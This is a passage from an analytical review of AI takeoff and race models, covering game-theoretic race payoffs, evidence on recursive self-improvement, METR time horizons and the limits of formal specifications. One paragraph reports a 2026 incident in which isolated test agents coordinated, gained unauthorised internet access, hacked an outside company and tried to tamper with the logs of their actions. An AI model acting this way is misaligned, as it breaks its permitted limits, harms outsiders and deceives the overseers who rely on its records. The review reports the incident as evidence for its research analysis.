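Companies might also restrain themselves in Gan's setting if they could respond to each other. With Gan's numbers, a company's expected payoff is about 3.3 times as high under the common rule as in the race, so the threat of a return to racing would give companies a strong reason to comply. Gan's conclusion that a voluntary pledge on speed would fail therefore depends partly on the assumption that companies choose only once. However, Fudenberg and Koh's race has no finish line. In a takeoff, the threat of renewed racing would weaken near the end, when most of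 the danger arises.

Fudenberg and Koh also study firms that see a rival's new capability only after a fixed delay, when the rival deploys it. In the middle range of hazard, firms maintain restraint only if this delay is short enough. A long delay helps the cheater, whereas a long response window in Gan's model helps the country that reacts.

### Whether a shared catastrophe deters anyone

A larger catastrophe should make everyone more careful, but Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may have no effect. Two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence worth V. Deployment costs I. It succeeds with probability π and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. If S is the share of the value that goes to the state that comes second, the payoffs are:

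- deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. With the invented values V = 10, I = 1, D = 20, π = 1/2 and S = 0, deploying first yields −6 and coming second yields −10, so a state would rather deploy first even though it expects a loss. If the other values stay the same, this holds for any V between 2 and 22, a range Tan calls the "suicide region". Doubling D to 40 raises the upper limit to 42.

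Two steps in Tan's published algebra are wrong, but the conclusion still holds. The condition for the region to exist should be D > SI/((1 − 2S)(1 − π)), which is always met if the second state gets nothing. The formula for how the region grows with D also has the wrong sign, because Tan subtracts the region's upper limit from its lower one.

The comparison leaves out the case where neither state deploys, which would give both states 0 in the example. A state that expects its rival to wait does better by waiting too, since 0 is more than −6. Mutual waiting is therefore also an equilibrium if each state simply chooses between deploying and waiting with these payoffs. Tan rules it out by assuming that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy at the first chance, so a state's own restraint would not prevent deployment.

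Tan considers two ways to close the region. One is a penalty of 2D that only a state that deploys an unsafe system would pay. In the example the penalty is 40, four times the value of the technology, and Tan concedes that nobody could post that much collateral. The other is to share the prize, with 48 percent going to the state that comes second. But a state that believes its own systems are safer than its rival's has an additional reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of success at 50 percent and its rival's at 40 percent, it would deploy first in the example even if the technology were worth nothing.

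In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a catastrophe also harms everyone, but a mutual pause can be stable because a state can expect its rival to pause. Mutual racing is the only stable outcome when the states are nearly equal and each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less harmful a catastrophe must be for a mutual pause to become stable.

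The states' choices depend on the cost they perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived cost is rising, citing open letters and polls, including one in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is only indirect evidence about governments, which might see the danger and still fear a rival more. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

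### From racing to restraint

| Model | Racing | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Gan, companies | Each chooses its own pace and keeps its findings private | One rule limits every company's research, or all publish at once |
| Gan, countries | Deterring a secret advance costs more than a country gains from the pause | The time to respond is long enough for affordable monitoring to deter cheating |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The hazard is low compared with the profit from speed | The hazard is higher, and rivals quickly see and answer a breach |
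| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Many firms share the available resources and the market is large | Resources are in fewer hands or the market is smaller |
| Tan | The rival will deploy first if a state waits | The second state gets nearly half of the prize, or only the deployer pays a large penalty |
| Roussel and colleagues | Catastrophe seems less bad than the rival's victory | Catastrophe seems much worse, and each state trusts the other to pause |

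The choice of model also affects how useful the White House Accord looks. In Gan's game between companies, outside audits don't change the incentive to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, audits could support restraint if they let companies see each other's internal capabilities sooner. The accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so it would have this effect only if the signatories did more than it requires.

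## How the models have fared against evidence

No takeoff has happened, so nobody can yet check the main prediction of any takeoff model. Researchers can still check a parameter, such as the returns parameter r, or an intermediate prediction, such as how fast AI improves before full automation. They can also check how well a model fits past data, but this is a weak test because models that disagree about the future often fit the past equally well. Race models instead need evidence about how companies and governments behave.

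### Is the feedback loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated whether AI already helps AI research enough for progress to accelerate by itself. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps people find better algorithms. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computing power if

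(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the first factor, r, to 1, because software efficiency, staff numbers and computing power for experiments have all roughly tripled each year. For the third factor, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. Among past AI systems, each doubling of training compute went with a gain of about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds the same amount.

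They found almost no evidence on the second factor, so they calculated how large it would have to be to keep the growth rate from falling. With r at 1, research effort has to triple whenever software efficiency triples. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index, so each point must raise research effort by about 15 percent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

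The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which would make the feedback loop a little over half as strong as it needs to be. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, and they think the engineers' estimate is probably too high.

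The conclusion depends heavily on how fast software efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates ranging from 2.5-fold a year for training at the largest scale to tenfold a year for all software improvements combined. METR's survey of technical workers found productivity gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, well below the fourfold gain at Anthropic. The table applies Cunningham and colleagues' formula to these inputs, keeping everything else unchanged. A result above 1 means that progress accelerates.

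| Yearly growth in software efficiency | AI has doubled productivity | AI has quadrupled productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

With the highest estimate in both places, the same calculation implies that a self-sustaining acceleration has already begun. The 9 percent gain per point is also an average. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, each of the last four points raised it by about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising.

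They also sketch a more cautious estimate of the missing factor. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI by the value of one index point relative to running more copies of the same AI. Older studies put this value at 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, progress would accelerate only if running AI took up more than half of all research spending, and at 0.15 even spending the whole budget on running AI would not be enough. No AI company publishes this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute that goes to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but without the starting level this growth doesn't show how close that part is to half.

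Even a real acceleration could be brief if AI helps with only some parts of the work. Suppose a training run has two steps that each use half of the computing power, and AI cuts the amount one step needs by a factor of a hundred. The total needed falls by only about half, and further progress on that step would save almost nothing more. Cunningham and colleagues call these brief accelerations growth spurts.

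METR has tried to measure AI's contribution to research directly, using the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Their 82 successive improvements cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026), METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each further 1 percent improvement. It gave six AI systems up to $10,000 per run, which at the human rate would buy about 4 percent. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up when checked, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people and AI achieve equal gains, and its estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. The newer systems were worth using for small improvements, but people were still the better investment for larger ones.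 The test covers one small project, and the human cost is very uncertain, but unlike a survey it measures research results.

### Researchers or computing power

The feedback calculation combines all research inputs into one quantity, "research effort". But AI research needs both labour and computing power for experiments, and in a software intelligence explosion only the labour grows. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution σ between the two. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives what an explosion would require for different values of σ.

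| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion with fixed computing power |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r times labour's weight in research is above 1 |
| Below 1 | ideas get easier to find as software improves |

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition implausible because it would allow an explosion even with a fixed number of human researchers and no AI help. Whether an explosion can occur therefore depends almost entirely on whether σ is above or below 1.

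They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of computing power, a company that can easily replace one with the other shifts strongly towards computing power. If companies minimise their costs, then

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

where K is computing power for research, L is staff, w is the wage and p is the price of computing power. This gave a σ of 2.58, so labour could easily replace computing power.

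But researchers may need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, which keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate, replacing raw computing power with the number of such experiments. They found a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company uses 100 times as much of it per researcher. Usage has risen more than proportionally to the fall in price, so σ is 2. Over the same period, the largest training runs grow a thousandfold. An experiment of that size now costs 100 times as much relative to wages, and the company runs a tenth as many per researcher. The number of experiments has fallen less than proportionally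 to the rise in their cost, so σ is 0.5.

The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. A later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 into experiments and 10 percent into final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed the same from year to year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. There is also some evidence against the first estimate. If raw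 computing power were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed σ, but σ changed completely.

Better records would be of limited help, because all the inputs grew together. Over the decade, computing power got cheaper, wages rose, companies hired more people and training runs became larger. A software intelligence explosion would multiply labour while computing power stayed fixed, and no company has ever been in that position.

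The growth of computing power also makes it hard to say what counts as software progress. Many algorithmic improvements pay off mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with

C = min(A, T) · T

where C is capability, A is software efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, and raising it further achieves nothing until the company gets more computing power. In such a world, past progress would be a poor guide to an explosion on fixed hardware. But researchers may have found algorithms for large training runs precisely because they expected larger runs. With hardware fixed, they might look for other kinds of improvement and find them.

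The effect on r can be large. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill use growth rates from a leading laboratory of 1.1 for software efficiency, 0.85 for staff and 1.3 for computing power, in natural-log units per year. If all progress is attributed to staff, r is 1.1 divided by 0.85, or about 1.3. If instead σ is 1 and computing power has a weight of two thirds, research input grows by 1.15 per year and r is 0.96. Automation multiplies only labour, which has a weight of one third, so the number that must exceed 1 is then about 0.3. The same growth rates suggest either acceleration or a rapid slowdown, depending on a weight that nobody has measured well.

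In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson quotes Epoch AI's remark that no good estimate of this substitution parameter existed. That is still a fair description. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments. If AI steadily improved such extrapolation, researchers could run more useful experiments on the same hardware.

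Experiments could separate the effects of inputs that have historically moved together. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets. As a much cheaper first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. They would also like companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. It would help if other groups did some of this work, since Whitfill is an author of all three studies. Sarma and colleagues recommend independent validation spread over several institutions.

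### Measurements of acceleration

Four published measurements bear on whether AI progress is speeding up.

| Measurement | Made by | Models it bears on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | METR | AI 2027 timelines forecast, AI Futures Model, Tadepalli's model | Unreliable for the longest tasks |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI | Cunningham and colleagues' feedback loop | One score for uneven abilities |
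| Share of research work that AI does with little supervision | Anthropic | Models that automate research task by task | Anthropic rates itself and publishes only totals |
| Speed-up of research at Anthropic | METR | Growth equations, the progress multiplier in AI 2027 | Most details are secret |

To measure an AI system's time horizon, METR needs both tasks that the system can do and tasks that are too hard for it. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) reports that METR put the model's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. At four months per doubling, that interval spans about 15 months of progress. In May 2026, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland thought a superhuman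 coder would need are about four and ten doublings beyond that limit.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the AI systems were the same. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35 and 57 percent and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, which made the trend line steeper. Two forecasters would have disagreed about the pace of progress if one had fitted a curve to the old estimates and the other to the new ones.

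Equal proportional increases in task length also don't necessarily bring equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Difficulty therefore rises much less between 3 and 30 minutes than between 30 minutes and 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in task length.

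This correction makes the recent acceleration look stronger. By Lee's figures, the best horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2023 to 40 minutes in December 2024, doubling every 6.3 months, mostly through the easier range. It then rose to 12 hours by February 2026, doubling every 3.4 months through the harder range. Growth was faster in the second period even if the true horizon for Opus 4.6 was only 5 hours.

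Sources disagree about what the speed-up means for the future. The AI Futures Project gives substantial weight to curves that become ever steeper. *METR Time Horizons* instead treats the faster pace as temporary. It attributes the pace to companies' rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from trial and error, and predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable part of their computing budgets. METR itself fits a plain exponential, which matched data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, the kind that reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, because its early part looks exponential and tiny differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. In the latest reading, from November 2026, Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The predicted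 slowdown had therefore not appeared by then, but this does little to show which view is right.

Critics question whether METR's tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's human reference times come from a very small and biased sample of people. He also lists ways in which METR acknowledges its tasks are unrealistic: a computer can score all of them, none involves other people or AI agents, and few penalize mistakes. Kinniment and colleagues describe METR's November update as evidence that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. In that update, AI systems did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This result fits Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between "narrow" capabilities, which are enough to improve algorithms, and "broad" capabilities, which the wider economy depends on. Narrow capabilities could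 accelerate without the broad ones.

Naam compares METR's trend with OpenAI's records of its staff's work. Between June and October 2026, the length of the tasks that AI completed there with 80 percent success grew much more slowly than METR's trend or AI 2027 would imply. This is a problem for any model that treats METR's horizon as a measure of work inside an AI company. However, the comparison covers only four months at one company, and employees may give harder work to a better system, which would hide some of its progress.

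One of METR's results also contradicts an assumption in Tadepalli's model, that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. People may therefore keep doing some short tasks for a long time. In Tadepalli's model this could hold back progress, although slow gains in efficiency set the tighter limit in 80 percent of the simulated draws. Knowing the horizon's exact growth rate would remove almost none of the model's uncertainty about an explosion.

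Cunningham and colleagues cite four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute. With software efficiency tripling each year, effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold. Each doubling adds 4.5 points to the capabilities index, so the index should rise by 16 to 18 points a year. Epoch AI's figure for the best systems since September 2024 is about 14 points a year. The model's prediction is reasonably close, though either the assumed growth of its inputs or their assumed effect on capability is somewhat too high.

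The index could rise steadily even if AI is contributing to research. Some of the extra research effort needed to maintain the pace may now come from AI instead of new staff. The index would accelerate only once AI's contribution more than made up for the growing difficulty of research.

**Automation and speed at Anthropic.** According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. This share doesn't measure how fast the work goes, but the production function in Davidson's takeoff simulation can relate the two. With his value of ρ, automating 26 percent of the work multiplies output by between 1.35 and 2.5, depending on how plentiful AI labour is. This agrees with METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, but both ranges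 are so wide that they were likely to overlap.

Other measures of the same speed-up give larger numbers. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and reported a fourfold gain in productivity. The gain is understandably smaller for productivity than for code, and smaller still for overall progress, because more code helps only if writing code was what slowed research down. A modeller who measured research effort by the amount of code would greatly overestimate the feedback.

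Some predictions about acceleration now have dates. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert gave it 20 percent and the median superforecaster 8 percent. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding beforehand which observations should change people's minds. For example, they say the assumptions behind long timelines would need revision if AI automated more than half of AI research.

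### Race models and the conduct of companies

No long series of measurements exists to test race models against. The human experiment on AI races comes closest to a controlled test. Contrary to the evolutionary model, people hardly changed how they played when the maximum risk rose from 60 to 90 percent, but they did respond to their rival's last move. This favours games in which rivals observe and respond to each other, such as Fudenberg and Koh's, over games in which everyone chooses once, such as the 2013 game and Gan's. But the players were individuals competing for a small prize, without the boards, lawyers and customers that a company has to consider.

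Few of the numbers in race models can yet be checked against evidence. Gan assumes that a company's computing power doubles every six months, which is close to the seven-month doubling time that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the world's AI chips. Gan's assumed split between capability and safety research is much harder to verify. The estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 does not separate the two. Nobody has measured how much speed a company gives up for a given reduction in risk, which is the central trade-off in almost every race model.

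Chan and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 internal AI agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the others. The agents coordinated through an improvised message board, gained unauthorised internet access, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face for private information and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The harm came from a company's internal testing and fell on an outsider, whereas in the 2013 game only the winner's finished AI can cause harm. The incident fits better with the version by Emery-Xu and colleagues in which any developer can cause a disaster, and with the part of Gan's hazard that comes from using an AI system before the takeoff is complete. *To regulate or not* leaves out harm to outsiders, and the incident shows why that omission matters.

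Companies' responses to such dangers are harder to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training and held back some releases in 2026, but Anthropic also dropped an earlier pledge to pause. Nearly every race model allows for both the pauses and the dropped pledge, so neither settles whether racing makes developers careless.

| Model | Why a company might pause | Why it might drop a pledge to pause | What would help to test it |
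|---|---|---|---|
| The 2013 game | Its lead is large enough to afford caution | Its lead has shrunk | How far ahead the company was each time |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The danger is high and it expects rivals to hold back too | It no longer expects rivals to hold back, or cannot see whether they do | Whether rivals slowed down soon afterwards |
| Gan, companies | A short delay removes a lot of risk from its own systems | Restraint by one company costs it more than it gains | Whether a binding rule for everyone lengthens pauses |
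| Roussel and colleagues | Catastrophe now seems worse than losing | Losing now seems worse than catastrophe | What its leaders believed beforehand |

A pause may also be unrelated to rivals. A company whose agents have just broken out of a test has other reasons to stop and repair its systems, including legal liability and the risk of losing its own data.

Each model has at least one quantity that outsiders cannot see, such as the size of a lead or a company's private estimate of the danger, so someone can usually find a value after an event that makes the model fit it. If a pause had a 60 percent chance under one model and a 50 percent chance under another, seeing one should raise the odds of the first model over the second by a factor of only 1.2. Ten independent pauses would raise them about sixfold, but pauses are far from independent when two companies are reacting to the same few incidents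 and to each other.

Public calls for a slower pace are even weaker evidence, because companies give up little by making them. In Gan's game, every company would do better under a common rule, but none gains by slowing down alone. A company that asks for a rule while it keeps racing therefore behaves as the model predicts. But a company that only wanted to slow its rivals could make the same request.

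The public record is also selective, because a company can announce a pause and keep quiet about work that continues, or delay a project without telling anyone. Chan and colleagues note that companies' voluntary reports on automated research are incomplete and uneven, and they propose standardised reports to governments and independent auditors. If such reports included the dates when each company started, slowed and resumed its main training runs, researchers could compare how a company acted when it was well ahead and when a rival was close. That comparison would be much closer to a test of the race models than any single pause is.

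## What formalisation distorts, and what it exposes

Better reports from AI companies would help test race models, but some weaknesses come from turning a claim into a formula or a program. A modeller has to decide what counts as capability, who makes choices, how time passes and what stays fixed. The table compares nine models on these points.

| Model | Capability | Who chooses | Time | Fixed in advance | Checks so far |
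|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-takeoff formula | World output | Nobody | Years | Lengths of the two doublings | Verdicts on sample growth paths |
| Two-developer specification | A level from 0 to 3 | Nobody; any permitted step can happen | Steps without a length | Permitted steps and the safe margin | Search of all 64 combinations of levels |
| Barrett and Baum's fault tree | Superintelligence, reached or not | Nobody | None | Six conditions and their gates | None against data |
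| Chan and colleagues' growth equation | Quality of AI software | Nobody | Continuous | Two exponents and the hardware | Estimates of the exponents from past research |
| Davidson's simulation | Share of cognitive tasks AI can do | Nobody; investment follows a schedule | Short steps | Training requirement, gap and schedule | Removal of draws that contradicted automation in 2023 |
| AI Futures Model | Coding ability and research taste | Nobody | Calendar dates | Shape of the time-horizon curve | Comparison with past time horizons |
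| *To regulate or not* | Speed of development | Developers that copy more successful ones | Rounds | Prize and risk of disaster | A similar game with 338 people |
| The 2013 race game | A random number | Teams that choose once | None | Payoffs and the rule for winning | Mathematical proof |
| Gan's game between companies | A scale from 0 to 1 | Three companies that each choose one pace | Months | Total risk and length of takeoff at full speed | Repeats with other inputs |

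The models that measure capability with some link to data, such as world output or METR's time horizon, have no players who make choices, and the models that do have such players use invented scales. None of the nine models can therefore predict how a company would react to a particular measured advance, such as a time horizon that doubles in two months, although many verbal claims about racing during a takeoff are about such reactions.

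### Formulas that miss their sentence

The obvious formula for Christiano's slow takeoff also accepted sudden jumps, because it compared only when the two doublings end. Mathematicians have the same problem when they translate theorems into Lean, a language whose proofs a computer checks step by step. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (for real numbers, one that is closed and bounded) attains its maximum. The Lean statement is false if the translator forgets to require that the set contain at least one point, and trivially true if the translator writes that for every point there is a point where the function is at least as large, because the two can be the same point.

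Modellers can reply that a formula makes such mistakes easier to find, because anyone can test it on a case with a known answer, such as the sudden jump used to test the slow-takeoff formula. Christiano's English sentence allowed both readings, so forecasters could answer questions about it without noticing that they had read it differently. The remedy is to test each formula on some cases it should accept and some it should reject.

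### When AI writes the model

This testing matters more now that language models write specifications. According to *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, a TLA+ expert's March 2026 newsletter, 4 percent of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub contain the word "Claude".

SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, written by the developers of Specula, an AI agent for writing specifications, describes asking Claude to model Etcd. Etcd is a database that runs on several servers and uses a protocol called Raft to keep them in agreement. Claude's specification had correct syntax and ran in the TLC model checker, but it was essentially the one from the original Raft paper and reflected very little of Etcd's details.

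The team then tested 11 language models on 11 real systems. Nearly all the specifications had correct syntax. To test whether they matched the systems, the team recorded real runs and split them into single steps, each with the state before and after. TLC then checked whether the specification allowed each step. The latest leading models averaged about 46 percent on this test, and 41 percent on a test of whether the specification satisfied the invariants and liveness properties it should.

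One failure involved ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates programs across many servers. When a ZooKeeper server changes its vote in an election, the new vote replaces the old one. Claude Sonnet's specification kept both votes, a common pattern in textbooks, so its count could include votes the real system had discarded.

A model of a takeoff can't be checked against source code or recorded steps, because a takeoff has neither. Someone who asks a language model to model today's AI companies could therefore get a textbook arms race, and no such check would catch it. Coding agents that can read a system's code do better, and Specula's developers report that it gets full marks on the current tasks, but this advantage also depends on having code to read.

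Passing the TLC model checker is weak evidence too. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading systems from 2025, each of which wrote 100 specifications from English descriptions. Only 30 of the 300 specifications (10 percent) passed TLC. Most of the failures were well-formed specifications with the wrong names, and supplying the names raised the pass rate to 18.7 percent. Of the 30 original passes, nine never left their initial state and another nine checked only that variables had the right type. The remaining 12, or 4 percent of all attempts, tested real behaviour.

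The newsletter gives an example of a test that can hardly fail. One step in an AI-written specification marks an attack as detected and also sets the decision to "block", and the property to check is that the decision is "block" whenever an attack is marked as detected. The newsletter's author also could not get Claude to write a good liveness property for a client, even with explicit instructions. This matters for takeoff models because the claim that a takeoff will happen is a liveness property.

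Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, explain that Lean can list every axiom a proof uses, but this list does not show a shortcut hidden in a definition. Such a shortcut changes the statement and leaves the proof valid. They describe a theorem in kinetic theory, the physics of large numbers of moving particles, that referred to a class of functions containing only the zero function. Lean accepted the theorem, and only human review revealed that it held trivially.

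Such faults are common. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automatic checks on about 10,000 problems, many of them overlapping, from collections used to test AI provers. The checks produced 4,833 warnings and mechanically certified the fault in 398 cases, for example with a counterexample. Some faults come from Lean's conventions, such as replacing any negative difference between natural numbers with zero, so that 2 − 3 is 0. If someone wrote the levels in the two-developer race as natural numbers, Lean would accept the claim that safety knowledge minus capability is never negative, however reckless the developers were.

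*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a check for theorems with contradictory assumptions. The check replaces the conclusion with an arbitrary statement and reruns the proof. If the proof still works, the assumptions probably contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. A theorem about the zeros of Fresnel integrals prompted the check. Its formal version had passed a test in which someone translates it back into ordinary language and compares it with the original, even though its assumptions could not all be true. Anyone who formalises an argument about takeoff could run a similar check by trying to prove the opposite conclusion from the same premises.

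### One number for many abilities

The time-horizon method in the AI 2027 forecast used one number to track most of AI's progress towards automating coding. A single number can hide which ability limits the speed of research. Suppose research consists of coding and choosing experiments, and each takes half of the time. One AI system makes coding 100 times as fast but doesn't help with choosing experiments, while another makes both tasks ten times as fast. An index that multiplies the two speed-ups gives both systems the same score, but the first roughly doubles the speed of research and the second makes it ten times as fast.

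The best defence of using one number for AI capability is that it works as long as different abilities improve together, and modellers can add another number when they don't. The AI Futures Project did this when it separated coding from research taste. The defence is weakest for the takeoff itself. Companies would then have a strong reason to train AI for the abilities that speed up AI research, so abilities that improved together in the past could stop doing so.

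### Conclusions that depend on the form

The choice of equation can determine a model's conclusion before anyone enters data. Ord showed this for growth equations that guarantee a singularity, and titotal objected that the AI 2027 forecast had a similar curve built in. In game-theoretic models, a small rule about which choices are available can affect the outcome as much as the players' aims do.

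The race between two equal teams is an example. Let winning safely be worth 1, losing to a safe rival 0, and a disaster −C. If both teams are fully safe, each expects 0.5. A team that cuts its safety by ε wins for certain and expects 1 − ε − εC. Mutual caution is therefore stable if

C > 1/(2ε) − 1

| Smallest cut a team can make | Disaster cost C needed for stable caution |
|---|---|
| 15 percentage points | above 2.3 |
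| 5 percentage points | above 9 |
| 1 percentage point | above 49 |
| no minimum | no cost is high enough |

In the 2013 game, teams can cut safety by any amount, however small. Equal teams therefore keep undercutting each other until they take no safety precautions at all, even if a disaster would be a million times as bad as winning would be good.

Modellers can reply that the rule is explicit and that others can change it. Emery-Xu and colleagues did so by adding luck, so that a tiny cut in safety raises the chance of winning only slightly. A disaster cost of 5 corresponds to an enmity of 1/6 in their game, and equal states then stay fully safe up to a decisiveness of 12. At that level, a state with a lead of 0.2 wins 92 percent of the time. The alarming result for equal teams therefore applies only when very small leads are almost certain to decide the race.

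### Exact dates from guessed inputs

In the main example of Gan's game between countries, a mutual pause stops being sustainable after month 18.9. This date is precise to a tenth of a month, but it depends on guesses about payoffs and monitoring costs. The inspections have never taken place, so a guess about their cost could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which is enough to postpone the date by more than a year or to rule out the pause from the start.

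The best reason to report decimals is that they make runs easier to compare. For example, the estimated effect of a slower restart by the leader may be roughly right even if the dates in both runs are wrong. A range would make the uncertainty clearer, but it covers only the uncertainty the modeller thought to include, as the revisions to the AI 2027 forecast showed.

### What is hard to write down

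In Gan's game between companies, each company is a single decision-maker that sets one pace for the whole takeoff. It has no board, staff or regulator, and it cannot change that pace after a narrowly avoided accident. Real companies do change their plans, as the training pauses of 2026 showed.

A modeller who thinks institutions are important may still leave them out so that a reader can see what the incentives alone would produce. If companies actually behave differently, the difference is a clue to what the model is missing. Modellers can also add some of the missing parts. Fudenberg and Koh let firms respond to each other at any moment, and Askell and colleagues represent trust as the probability that a rival will cooperate.

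A number for trust measures only its level, but policymakers would also want to know how an inspection, a broken promise or a new chief executive would change it. If the modeller sets the probability in advance, the model also cannot represent what happens when public talk about a race changes that probability.

### Talk of a race as a cause of racing

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), treat describing AI development as a race as a risk in itself, in addition to the risks of an actual race, because the description can help to cause one. If officials and companies believe that a rival is racing, they have more reason to race, and the rival then sees them doing it.

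Whether talk can have this effect depends on the game. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a company cuts safety whatever it expects its rival to do, so talk about the rival changes nothing. Talk can matter when racing and restraint are both equilibria. In the earlier example, two equal teams face a disaster cost of 5 and choose between full safety and a 15-point cut. Each team should be careful if it thinks there is more than a 52 percent chance that its rival will be careful. If a publicity campaign lowered both teams' estimates from 60 to 45 percent, two careful teams would start racing, even though the technology and their aims had stayed the same.

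Politicians and companies often describe AI development as a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that officials and companies use this idea to oppose regulation. In 2025 OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. The same year, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters argued that the United States would lose the race without it. The moratorium did not become law.

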